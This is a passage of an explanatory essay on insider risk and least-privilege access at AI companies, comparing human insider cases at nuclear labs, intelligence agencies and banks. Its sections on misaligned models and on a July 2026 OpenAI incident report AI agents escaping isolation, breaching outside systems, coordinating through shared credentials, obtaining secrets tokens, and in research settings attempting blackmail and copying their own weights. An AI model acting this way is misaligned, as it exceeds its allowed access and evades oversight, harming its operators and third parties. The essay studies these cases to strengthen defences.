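Pass-through access still gives users everything their accounts can reach, including access left over from earlier jobs, and makes that material much easier to find. An agent's memory could also expose restricted data. OpenAI's assistant can save corrections from a conversation either for one user or for everyone, and a correction based on a restricted table could reveal something about the table if a user saved it for everyone. An answer can also be more sensitive than any of its sources. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should decide whether a user may see a response that an agent has assembled from several sources.

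Checking a user's permissions doesn't protect restricted documents that the company has used to train the assistant, because the model may reproduce what it learned without retrieving a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend that companies review any use of sensitive research knowledge as training data and keep the resulting models within the same security boundary. For example, an evaluation team that can't read the design documents shouldn't be able to query a model trained on them.

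The argument for this risk is stronger than the public evidence for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier AI companies are increasingly concerned about it. Their main example is a 2025 flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and passwords from private repositories. This shows that an assistant can leak what it reads, but the attackers had to exploit a flaw to get the data, while the researcher in the earlier example only had to ask for it.

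### Whether a misaligned model is like an insider

The assistant in the example does what its user asks. A misaligned model, which pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend, could misuse its permissions without anyone asking it to. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 memorandum to the US government by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, argues that organizations should treat such a model as an insider. Most of the memorandum's authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

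Pistillo and colleagues start from the government's definition of insider risk, which covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". AI models increasingly have authorized access, including on classified military networks. In research settings, models have also sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, secretly used restricted tools and tried to copy their own weights. Existing rules mostly define an insider as a person, so programmes against insider threats may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still work if a model evades the tests and monitoring.

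AI agents closely resemble human insiders in the access they can have and the harm they can do. A file store gives an employee's account and a model's account the same access if both have permission, and a stolen or altered file does the same damage in either case. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that bad behaviour in artificial tests doesn't mean a model will behave that way in use, although they cite a few real anomalies.

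Their conclusion that the two risks are "functionally indistinguishable" goes further than this supports. Because the definition doesn't require intent, it also covers a faulty backup program that deletes a database. Meeting the definition is a good reason to include models in an insider programme, but it doesn't establish that a model is as likely as an employee to do harm, or that measures designed for employees will work on models.

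Employee vetting doesn't transfer easily to AI agents, because a background check looks at a person's history, debts and relationships, which a model doesn't have. A company can instead test the same model in thousands of situations, including ones it could never stage for an employee. The results are less reassuring if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and they may not hold for the next version.

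Deterrence is weaker still for agents, which don't have careers or freedom to lose as employees do. Some older proposals gave each person a budget for risky access and assumed that people would use it carefully to avoid an audit. An agent "has no fear of audit", as Parkinson and colleagues put it, so a separate system has to enforce its limits.

One proposal is that agents start with little access and borrow more for a limited time, at a price that rises with the power of the permission. The price also rises as an agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. If the session has already involved a share φ of the combination, the system multiplies the price by 1/(1 − φ). In this example, the multiplier is 1.5 after one of the three elements and 3 after two, and the system refuses the third at any price. How well this would work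 in practice is an open question.

Agents are easier than people to limit to the permissions each task requires. Companies give people access by role because nobody could reset each person's permissions for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when the task arrives, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found this feasible. It argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes, but this holds only if the agent can't obtain a credential elsewhere.

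A thousand identical copies of a model may all have the same weakness, which a company wouldn't expect of a thousand employees. This undermines two-party authorization if one copy proposes a change and another approves it, since whatever misleads the first may also mislead the second. Copies can also pool what they find if they have a shared place to store it.

### Shared access in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

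In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks.

The agents ran in separate environments, but many of these environments could reach the same internal service that supplied software packages, and many used the same credential for it by design. OpenAI reported that agents used this credential to leave messages for one another, without exploiting any flaw. Access that looked harmless for each agent had given them all a shared place to exchange information, which eventually included other credentials.

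OpenAI's first remedy removed a shared credential but did not contain the agents. On July 5, OpenAI took the service offline after finding that someone had gained administrator control of it. It then removed the credential from new research workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet and were exchanging messages through the rebuilt service, which they could still connect to without the old credential. On July 19, agents also gained control of a connected cloud cluster and obtained tokens for the systems that store OpenAI's secrets and manage its cloud identities.

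Removing excess permissions alone would not have prevented this, because the agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws. Narrower connections could have limited what they could reach through each flaw. After July 20, OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment. It has since announced that high-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, though they may use saved web content when a task requires it. Other research workloads may connect only to approved destinations. Separate controls will stop a workload from changing its own network boundaries, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk workloads still share.

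OpenAI also restricted access to the models involved. By July 23, it had locked the weights and reported that all workloads using that family of internal models were shut down. It later found another, little-used checkpoint, which it shut down on July 29. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. The late discovery illustrates how hard it is to account for every copy of a model, even during an emergency.

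OpenAI now uses AI models to help look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between its systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Such a program needs to read settings across much of the company, which would make its own account valuable to an intruder. But it doesn't need permission to change them, and OpenAI advises other organizations to begin with read-only scans.

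## Insider cases at nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies

Cases of AI agents misusing their access go back only a few years, but nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies have dealt with human insiders since the 1940s. Official inquiries have documented what some of these insiders could access, what they took and who might have stopped them. The table sorts six American cases by whether the person's job required the access.

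| Person | Job | Did the job require the access? | How the material got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Bomb physicist, Los Alamos, 1944–46 | Yes | Written notes handed to a courier |
| Wen Ho Lee | Weapons scientist, Los Alamos, 1990s | Yes, inside the secure division | Open network, then portable tapes |
| Contract archivist | Scanning old records, Los Alamos, 2006 | Yes | Portable drives and printed pages |
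| Robert Hanssen | FBI agent, 1976–2001 | Often in earlier jobs, rarely in his last | Paper and disks carried out of the office |
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor, 2012–13 | In part | Removable media |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard IT worker, 2022–23 | To run the network, but not to read the intelligence on it | Typed notes, later photographs of printouts |

### Access the job required

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico, with the British scientists helping to build the atomic bomb. He worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. He needed to know the design to do his job, so least privilege would not have kept it from him.

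Fuchs had been a communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. The British security service had reports of his politics but cleared him anyway, and the Americans relied on that clearance. Decrypted Soviet messages led investigators to him only in 1949, and he confessed the next year. Britain then began to check the backgrounds of people in sensitive posts much more thoroughly.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had a rule that people should know everything their own job required and nothing else. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, thought the scientific problems were too closely connected for that. Under their compromise, scientists could talk freely inside the fence, including at a regular colloquium on the whole laboratory's progress, while Groves kept the site isolated, had its mail censored and restricted contact with the rest of the project.

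Events partly supported Oppenheimer's view. In the summer of 1944, one group's measurements showed that the planned plutonium gun would not work, and within weeks he had reorganized much of the laboratory around implosion. That would have been harder if few people had understood the problem. But openness also gave Fuchs more to report. He attended a 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb and later passed on what he knew about the weapon. Groves's rule might have kept some of this from him, but not the implosion design, which was the most valuable secret he had.

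### Copying that nobody stopped

Wen Ho Lee needed nuclear weapons files for his job at Los Alamos, but he copied them to places where he had no authority to put them. He worked in X Division, which designed nuclear weapons and had the tightest security at the laboratory. In *Statement for the Record*, US attorney general Reno and FBI director Freeh (2000) told two Senate committees that Lee had moved the equivalent of 400,000 pages from the secure part of the laboratory's computer system to an open part that people could reach from outside. He then copied the files onto ten portable tapes. The work took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. The system had safeguards against moving such files by accident, but Lee was able to override them.

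Investigators could have found the files years earlier. In 1994 the government received information that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, but nobody examined his computer. After he came under investigation and lost his access, he deleted files and repeatedly tried to re-enter secure areas, once at 3:30 a.m. on Christmas Eve.

A grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee on 59 counts in December 1999, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. On September 13, 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Lee admits using an unsecured computer to download a national defence document onto a tape and keeping the tape where he knew he was not allowed to have it. He also swears that he never intended to give the tapes to anyone unauthorized. The agreed sentence was 278 days, which he had already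 served. According to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*, Judge James Parker said, "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee," for how the executive branch had held him.

Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and seven of the tapes were still missing when he pleaded guilty. Just before the hearing, he revealed that he had also made copies. The Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the material as not classified at the time, but Reno and Freeh said that the Energy Department had classified it as secret and never changed its assessment. They also acknowledged that the lead FBI agent had given incorrect testimony, but denied that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ancestry. The case still shows that one person could take a large part of a laboratory's most sensitive files out of its secure system over many weeks without anyone stopping him.

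Congress had by then voted to create a separate agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, to run the weapons laboratories, but the problem continued. In October 2006, police on a drug investigation searched a home near Los Alamos and found classified documents from the laboratory, some on paper and some on portable drives. A contract archivist, whose job of scanning old records required access to them, had taken them home. She said she did so to catch up on work. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation.

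The Energy Department's inspector general found that Los Alamos had left computer ports open, so people could copy classified files to portable devices. The laboratory then began blocking ports and reducing its stock of classified media. Lee had copied files deliberately over a long period, while the archivist seems to have been careless. A rule requiring a second person for any transfer of files to portable media would have hindered both.

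### Reading beyond the job

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who specialized in Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. He exposed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviet authorities executed. Much of his most damaging material came from jobs that did require broad access. In October 1985 he gave the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, the names of the FBI's two most important Soviet sources, soon after leaving a unit that analysed such cases. (Aldrich Ames, a spy in the CIA, had already named them.)

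From 1995 the FBI lent Robert Hanssen to the State Department, where his duties took a few hours a day and nobody supervised him. The FBI gave him a computer connected to its Automated Case Support system, which held its investigation records. He could open thousands of classified documents he had no need to know about, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's report on his case, *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). Most of what he gave the Russians in his last period of spying came from his searches of that system.

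Hanssen used only his ordinary permissions on this system. Senser (2002), the executive in charge of FBI security, told the Senate that Hanssen did not need to "hack" it. The Webster Commission's *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) explains why he could read so much. His headquarters rank gave him access to cases normally restricted to the field office that had opened them. Staff had received little training in restricting files, and some didn't know it was possible. About 500 of the documents he opened should have been more tightly restricted. Staff often filed the same document twice, once in a restricted case file and again in an open administrative one. When he could not open a document, he could often read an unrestricted summary, and he found these summaries "very revealing".

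He also used access left over from earlier jobs, which is privilege creep in the strict sense. The commission reports that he would walk into units where he had once worked, log on to computers that were not connected to the main network, and retrieve secrets such as the identities of foreign agents.

The clearest warning was in the system's logs, which showed that Hanssen had searched for his name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians, to see whether the FBI was investigating him. He would have had trouble explaining these searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing. When technicians found password-breaking software on his computer, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and nobody recorded the incident in his personnel or security file. He later said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk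 of detection was very great. A convicted spy's account of his motives deserves some suspicion, but Hanssen did break off contact in 1991, when he knew the FBI and CIA were starting to search for a spy.

Loose access also made Hanssen harder to find. Saltzer and Schroeder had argued that if fewer people held a privilege, there would be fewer suspects when it was misused. After the Soviet Union arrested the two sources, an FBI task force tried to work out who had betrayed them. It couldn't establish who in the FBI had known about them, because the bureau tracked documents poorly and often ignored the need-to-know rule. The task force investigated no one who had known about the cases, and in the 1990s the FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer.

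The FBI's New York office protected itself by generally refusing to upload certain national security information to the case system, against FBI policy. Its agents had tested the system in 1995, and an intern with ordinary access got into several restricted files in an afternoon. The Webster Commission found that Hanssen's use of the system put only two of New York's human sources at risk, through paper documents that other offices had uploaded, while many sources run by the Washington office were compromised. The offices differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but these cases offer no closer comparison of restricted and open storage. New York's refusal also meant that investigators elsewhere could not find the information it had withheld.

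The FBI was slow to correct the weaknesses. It introduced more lie-detector tests and a new security division, but in 2003 every agent in the Counterintelligence Division at headquarters could still open all of the division's cases. The bureau chose not to repair its old case system because it expected to have a replacement soon, but it abandoned the replacement in 2005. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) followed up on the office's 21 recommendations from the Hanssen inquiry. According to Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*, the FBI had created a unit to look for spies in its ranks but had not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by staff.

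Edward Snowden had the kind of access that computer administrators hold in most organizations. In 2012 he was a contractor maintaining systems in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. His work included moving large numbers of files between servers. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor Edward Snowden* (2016) describes how he used two ordinary downloading tools, already on the network for administrators, to copy internal web pages in bulk. He then searched colleagues' personal network drives, which his job didn't require. The committee says he also got some colleagues to give him their credentials, which he used to open material he couldn't reach with his own.

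The amount Snowden copied did not trigger an alert, because moving a lot of data was part of his job. A fellow administrator noticed how full his personal drive was but accepted his explanation. In March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor as an analyst, with access to more documents. His new desk lacked the type of computer he had been using to get files off the network, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours, though he had no work reason to be there. Like Hanssen, he kept his earlier means of access after changing jobs.

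The committee put the total at 1.5 million documents. It argued that fairly simple changes would have greatly reduced that number or stopped him: detecting misuse of the downloading tools, disabling removable media for staff who didn't need it, and requiring two people for any transfer to such media. The NSA adopted a similar programme, which also aimed to cut the number of administrators with broad access, but had not finished all of it three years later.

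This account of Snowden comes from one side. The committee did not interview him or his co-workers, to avoid interfering with a prosecution, and relied on officials who had read other people's interviews. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics rejected the committee's conclusions. He says he acted to expose unlawful surveillance, and in 2015 a US appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized the bulk collection of phone records, one of the programmes he revealed. The dispute over his motives has little bearing on how he got the files, but a company that wants fewer leaks has reason to give staff a way to raise serious complaints that they can trust.

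The same problem occurred in a much more junior job. Jack Teixeira maintained networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. From 2022 he shared classified intelligence, some of it about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on Discord, an online chat service. He needed a clearance and an account to keep the network running, but the account also let him open intelligence reports unrelated to his work.

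The Air Force inspector general found that his supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence or taking notes on it several times, and had told him to stop. Some of them knew enough to report him to security officers but did not, partly because they feared an overreaction. Prompt reports might have shortened the leak by several months. The unit had also encouraged its IT staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. The briefings gave them more information than they needed to know and made it harder for colleagues to tell when someone's curiosity had gone too far. On night shifts, nobody monitored what people printed.

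The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). The Air Force took the unit off its intelligence mission. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

Privilege creep was not the main cause in any of the six cases. Hanssen's access from his old units and Snowden's from his old desk are the only clear examples of access outlasting a job, and both men had richer sources. Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira mostly relied on access that their organizations gave to everyone in their position, which was far more than any one person needed. An access review would probably not have removed it. A reviewer would have agreed that Teixeira should have an account on the network, so it would have been more useful to ask which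 documents the account should open.

### Information held too tightly

Intelligence agencies have also done harm by restricting information too much. The 9/11 Commission reported that the CIA had learned by early 2000 that one suspected al-Qaeda member had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI agent in New York then asked to join the search for one of them, but colleagues refused because they misunderstood the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations. Both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. Nobody can be sure that sharing the information would have prevented the attacks, but few people were in a position to connect it.

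The commission blamed overclassification on incentives, because officials risked punishment for sharing too much but faced no penalty for classifying too much. Most companies have the opposite incentives. Whether an organization shares too much or too little seems to depend on which mistake gets people into trouble.

In October 2001, senior FBI managers removed the default access limits on many types of case in the bureau's case system, because the restrictions had hampered agents investigating the September 11 attacks. They gave staff less than a day to ask for exceptions and essentially did not consult the bureau's security officials. The change, probably unintentionally, gave agents across the FBI access to intelligence wiretap material, which the law restricts in criminal cases. The Webster Commission accepted that the change might be defensible, but saw little the FBI could do to reverse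 it, since people had already had access to the files.

The 9/11 Commission wanted "need to share" to replace "need to know", but its proposal kept limits on access. Agencies would let one another search their databases, while controls on each piece of data would determine who could read it. A searcher could then discover that relevant information existed and ask for it. Hanssen's use of file summaries shows the difficulty, because a description detailed enough to help a colleague can also help a spy.

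### What carries over to AI companies

The known cases are a selected sample. Soviet messages exposed Fuchs, police in a drug case found the archivist's documents, and the FBI identified Hanssen from information it received in late 2000. Lee's tapes came to light during an investigation into a suspected leak to China. Snowden named himself, and Teixeira's documents turned up online. No access review or copying alarm first exposed any of the six. Insiders who took material quietly and whose foreign contacts kept the secret may never appear in the record, and people who gave up because they couldn't open a file don't appear either. The cases can show how access contributed to harm, but not how often insiders steal or how many thefts access limits prevent.

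The technical weaknesses in these cases carry over most directly to AI companies. In a company's shared code repository, as in the FBI's case system, one ordinary permission can open the records of many projects. Like Snowden, engineers who run training clusters move large files as part of their jobs, so an alarm based on volume alone may miss a theft or go off every day. A second copy of a model's weights in a less protected folder creates the same gap as the FBI documents that staff filed twice.

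The Fuchs case is the closest parallel to a leak of algorithmic insights. A researcher who helps develop a training method can explain it to someone else without copying a file, and the company can't withhold the method from the researcher without giving up their work on it. Compartmentalization can still limit how many other methods the researcher learns. AI companies therefore face the same dispute as Groves and Oppenheimer, but the compromise that settled it depended on conditions the companies don't have.

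Los Alamos could allow free discussion partly because its scientists lived behind a fence, with censored mail and little contact with outsiders. AI researchers go home each evening, carry personal phones and often know people at rival companies, where they may soon work themselves. Open discussion is therefore riskier inside an AI company, because what employees hear at work can reach a competitor much more easily.

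Government agencies can also investigate their staff more deeply than a private employer usually can. All six people had passed government security checks, so clearance cannot replace limits on access. These cases do not show that clearances are useless, because millions of people have held them without any known betrayal, and nobody can tell from the failures how many would-be spies the checks turned away.

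Criminal penalties differ too. The single count to which Lee pleaded guilty carried up to ten years in prison, and laws on defence information apply even when nobody sells the information. Most of an AI company's secrets are commercial, so it relies mainly on employment contracts, dismissal and trade-secret law. Agencies still lost a great deal to people using ordinary accounts, despite having stronger deterrents than an AI company that gives its staff equally broad access.

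## Insider cases in banks

Banks, like AI companies, are private employers, and they depend heavily on separation of duties. Trading firms apply it by dividing the work on each trade among three departments. Traders in the front office buy and sell. The middle office records the trades and checks the traders' positions and earnings. The back office confirms each trade with the counterparty, the firm on the other side, and then exchanges the money and securities.

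Someone who both makes and confirms trades can hide a loss. Suppose a trader loses €10 million and then records an invented trade that seems to have gained €10 million. A colleague who had to confirm the trade would contact the counterparty and learn that it never happened, but if the trader confirms it himself, the loss can stay hidden until the bank runs short of cash. Separating the two jobs works only if the person confirming trades gets information from somewhere other than the trader.

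### One man in charge of both offices

The British bank Barings let Nick Leeson run both the front and back offices of its Singapore business in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Leeson reported low-risk positions in which each purchase on one exchange was supposedly matched by a sale on another. The case study *Not Just One Man* uses figures from the official inquiry to show that his real positions were in an error account, which firms normally use to correct mistakes.

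By the end of 1994 he had lost more than £200 million. The Independent judged that Barings could still have survived if anyone had noticed then, but the losses grew rapidly over the next two months, and the bank collapsed in February 1995. *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* puts the final loss at £827 million. It also accuses the inquiry, which the governor of the Bank of England chaired, of sparing the Bank. The inquiry did criticise Barings, and Lord Eatwell, opening a House of Lords debate on its findings, listed "a total management failure" among the causes of the collapse (Hansard, 1995).

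Leeson didn't need leftover permissions, because his managers had put him in charge of both trading and settlement. A reviewer who checked each permission separately would have found that he needed it for his work, even though it was dangerous for one person to hold both roles.

### What Kerviel used

The French bank Société Générale kept its front and back offices separate, but in January 2008 it lost €4.9 billion through one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. His job was to trade a type of option and offset the risk. Instead, he secretly bet on the direction of the market, and by January 18 he had built a €49 billion position on a desk whose risk limit was €125 million. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing the position, partly offset by €1.5 billion he had gained and hidden the year before.

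Kerviel had worked in the middle office before he became a trader. Popular accounts differ on whether he used access he had kept from that job, colleagues' passwords or only his knowledge of the checks. The best evidence is *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of Société Générale's internal inspectors, who found three kinds of false entry.

| False entry | Number found | What it hid | Why checks missed it |
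|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trades that seemed to offset his real ones | 947 | Risk, and gains or losses on open positions | He cancelled them before anyone confirmed or settled them |
| Invented purchases and sales of equal size at different prices | 115 | Gains or losses already made | He mostly cancelled these in time too |
| Corrections to the calculated value of his positions | At least 9 | Earnings during the month | Staff checked corrections only at the end of the month |

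He could enter the invented trades with a trader's ordinary permissions. Only trading assistants were supposed to make the corrections, but the system didn't stop traders from making them. This excess access came from a gap in the system's design, and the inspectors' account of his methods includes no access kept from his earlier job.

Closing the gap would not have achieved much by itself. Seven of the nine corrections were entered under the identifier of Kerviel's assistant, who also entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades. The assistant worked in the operations division, which was independent of the traders, and was supposed to be the first check on Kerviel's work. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but couldn't question the assistant during the criminal investigation, and left the matter to the courts.

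Investigators found no case in which Kerviel had used another person's identifier without that person's knowledge. Société Générale had at first suspected seven incidents of improper access, but according to its *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), bank staff had misread the evidence. The bank still made biometric identification one of its first remedies. That may have been worthwhile for other reasons, but it wouldn't have stopped a trader logged in as himself.

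Knowledge of the checks explains much more of the Kerviel case than stolen or leftover access does. Kerviel knew when each check took place, chose types of trade that nobody would confirm for weeks, and varied them so that he rarely had to explain himself to the same people. His years in the middle office probably helped, but the inspectors documented what he knew without tracing where he had learned it.

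Kerviel also lacked supervision for two and a half months after his manager resigned in January 2007, because nobody took over the manager's daily checks. In March he approved the earnings of his own main trading account, and by the end of that month he had a hidden position of about €5.5 billion. The bank's inspectors concluded that his superiors never knew about his hidden positions. The bank had an interest in that conclusion, but the inspectors also severely criticized those superiors for how many warnings they had ignored.

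### Alerts closed on the trader's word

The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. (An earlier press article, *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, gives a total of 93.)

Support staff mostly followed their procedures, which required them to clear up discrepancies. Kerviel made this easy by cancelling or changing the trade, or by offering an explanation, which he supported with a forged email seven times. In June 2007 accountants found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank and one of its subsidiaries. They accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty and did not tell their superiors. An employee who questioned Kerviel in January 2008 later admitted not having understood his answer.

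That last exchange concerned eight invented trades. Kerviel had changed their counterparty from a subsidiary to an outside firm, which produced a risk figure so high that staff suspected an error. He cancelled the trades in the live records on January 9, and the risk department considered the matter closed the next day. But the accountants who calculated how much capital the bank needed were working from a copy of the data they had received on January 8, which still included the trades and which Kerviel could not alter. They kept asking for documents. Kerviel then named a different bank as the counterparty, and a manager suggested calling it directly. The call exposed the fraud because Kerviel could not control the other bank's answer.

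Three years later the Swiss bank UBS lost $2.3 billion in a similar way. Kweku Adoboli, a trader on its exchange-traded funds desk in London, invented trades to hide his positions. UBS's system let him record a trade with an "internal" counterparty without naming the part of the bank involved. A court convicted him of fraud in 2012 and sentenced him to seven years in prison.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) rests mainly on an investigation by an outside firm that UBS appointed at regulators' request. According to the notice, a reorganization moved Adoboli's desk to a new division in April 2011, but reports on the desk's cancelled, changed and late fund trades kept going to its previous supervisor. The matching report for futures didn't work until August 26, and then went only to the traders.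 A company that forgets to remove a transferred employee's permissions may just as easily forget to redirect the checks on that employee.

Operations staff at UBS saw their main job as helping traders resolve discrepancies, and some hoped to become traders. Junior staff had come to expect many discrepancies from Adoboli's desk, so new ones didn't stand out. During August he asked for $1.6 billion of profits and losses to be kept out of the usual figures, and a junior controller agreed without properly questioning it. The desk had also broken its risk limits four times that summer. After one breach, its supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit but reminded them to ask permission before exceeding a limit.

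After the Kerviel case, UBS reviewed its own controls and found nothing that a rogue trader could systematically exploit for long. The reviewers noticed that reports on cancelled trades were ineffective and that support staff were reluctant to challenge traders. They also suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded funds business. A follow-up in December 2010 concluded that new software and training had dealt with both problems, and that a recent audit had made the separate review unnecessary. By then Adoboli had been concealing trades, on a smaller scale, for two years. The FSA had also been satisfied with the bank's plans.

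### Restricted data in an open folder

The theft of information by an insider at Desjardins, a Canadian group of credit unions, is closer to what an AI company has to fear than the falsified records of Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Desjardins’ compliance with PIPEDA following a breach of personal information* (2020) describes the breach, which affected nearly 9.7 million people.

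Desjardins kept customer data in two large databases, one for banking and one for credit. Only certain employees could open personal information in the banking database. Some of the thief's colleagues in marketing had this access, though he did not. In September 2017 and November 2018, they copied confidential data from the database into folders on the marketing department's shared drive. Everyone in the department could open those folders. Staff also used a script to copy personal information from the credit database to the drive every month from January 2016 to June 2018.

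The thief wrote his own scripts to collect the data his colleagues had left there. For at least 26 months, he moved this data to his work computer and then to USB keys. According to media reports, he sold some of it to a private lender.

The restriction on the banking database worked as intended throughout, and an access review would have correctly found that the thief couldn't open its confidential data. But colleagues who were allowed to read the data had copied it elsewhere, and the copies took on the permissions of their new location, as a checkpoint does when it is copied into a project folder. The colleagues could have used a restricted folder on the same drive. They broke the rules on where to put the data, apparently without meaning any harm, and several people knew about the monthly copying.

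Desjardins had screened the thief before hiring him and found nothing of concern. He was a high performer whom many colleagues relied on. The organization had at least 13 policies on protecting information, including one against storing personal information on private devices, but its computers accepted private USB keys. Desjardins had already found in an internal study that such keys posed a high risk of data loss, and it was installing software to address that risk during the thefts. It learned of the thefts from the police in Laval, Quebec, who had come across evidence in another investigation.

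The data stolen from Desjardins included 3.9 million inactive files, some inactive for decades, which the company had no procedure for destroying. Deleting them would have protected the customers in those files even if every other control had failed.

### Excess access in financial firms

None of the four cases depended on permissions left over from an earlier job, but banks have many such permissions. Sinclair, Smith and colleagues described what they saw on visits to retail and investment banks in *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007). Some of the team spent three weeks in the security group of one investment bank and interviewed security staff at others in New York.

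The study reports examples from bank staff in which 50 to 90 percent of the people with access to a particular data store also had old access to information they no longer needed. People tend to mention the bad cases, so these figures don't measure how common the problem is across the sector.

The embedded researchers also saw one bank finish a review of every application relevant to its financial reporting. The review cut most employees' entitlements by 30 to 50 percent. It removed some access that people needed, because the descriptions on the review form were unclear or because one application had a hidden dependency on another. The bank's staff couldn't say how much safer the cuts had made the bank.

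Constant reorganization made the work harder. During a few months of the review, one group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 changes to its structure, so reviewers had to work from an out-of-date snapshot. Another bank had spent two years defining standard roles to simplify matters, and ended up with 11,000 of them.

The study also uses the term "toxic combination" for a set of permissions that lets someone break the rules, like those of the engineer who could both propose and approve a change. Its example is a clerk who can still write cheques after a promotion that also lets them delete the records. Leeson got this kind of combination from his managers rather than by changing jobs.

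### Which remedies suit a research laboratory

A bank's books have to balance, so an invented trade eventually leads to missing cash or to a counterparty that knows nothing about it, and a trading firm's checks are designed to find such discrepancies. Copying a file creates no such discrepancy, because the original stays where it was. This limits how much an AI lab can learn from banks' experience, since lab staff spend most of their day reading, writing and discussing.

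Separation of duties suits the few actions in a laboratory that resemble transactions, such as giving an account access to model weights, moving the weights out of secure storage or changing a recorded test score, because a second person can examine a specific request before it takes effect. The bank cases suggest that this person should check the system's own records of what is moving and where, since approvers who ask the researcher for an explanation will usually get a plausible one. It also matters whom the approver works with, as Kerviel's assistant reported to a separate division on paper but spent every day helping him. Requiring a second signature for every document a researcher opens would be unworkable, so separation of duties can do little to protect algorithmic insights.

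Regular access reviews, which banks call recertification, would probably not have stopped any of these four men if reviewers had considered permissions one by one. Searching for toxic combinations, meaning pairs of permissions that no one should hold together, is more promising. A laboratory could list these pairs, such as permission to submit a model for testing and permission to edit the test results, and have software check for them whenever someone changes teams. This is much less work than judging thousands of permissions, and it doesn't depend on a manager's memory.

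Many banks also make traders take an unbroken period of leave, often two weeks, while someone else handles their positions, because some frauds need daily attention. Kerviel had to keep cancelling invented trades and replacing them. He was reluctant to take holidays, and a senior manager formally raised this four times, without result. He might well have been caught if the bank had insisted that he take leave. But one case can't show how often compulsory leave exposes fraud.

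In an AI lab, leave could expose someone who has to keep adjusting a falsified evaluation or hiding an unauthorized program on the computing cluster, but only if the company also suspended the person's remote access. It would not expose a researcher who had already copied a file, and a thief like the one at Desjardins could resume stealing afterwards. Leave can also weaken other controls when the absent person is a supervisor. UBS's auditors found in 2010 that the bank had no effective procedure for handing over supervisors' duties while they were away.

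Some of the changes Desjardins made after the theft suit AI labs better than compulsory leave does. It blocked removable storage across the organization, began scanning shared folders for confidential information, and built a restricted environment where analysts can use the data but can't freely take it out. Small file transfers used to need no approval, but approval now depends on how sensitive the contents are. A lab has even more reason to make that change, because a valuable algorithmic insight can be short enough to fit in a small file.

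## Insider cases in technology and AI companies

Many employees at technology companies have tools that can open any customer's account. They use these tools to reset passwords, answer complaints and remove abusive posts, and nobody knows in advance which customers will need help. The simplest design lets all these employees see every account, so an ordinary permission gives each of them far more access than their job requires, as it did in the FBI's case system. AI companies also have customer accounts to protect, but their most important cases so far involve engineers who took research information or are accused of taking it.

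### Tools that open every account

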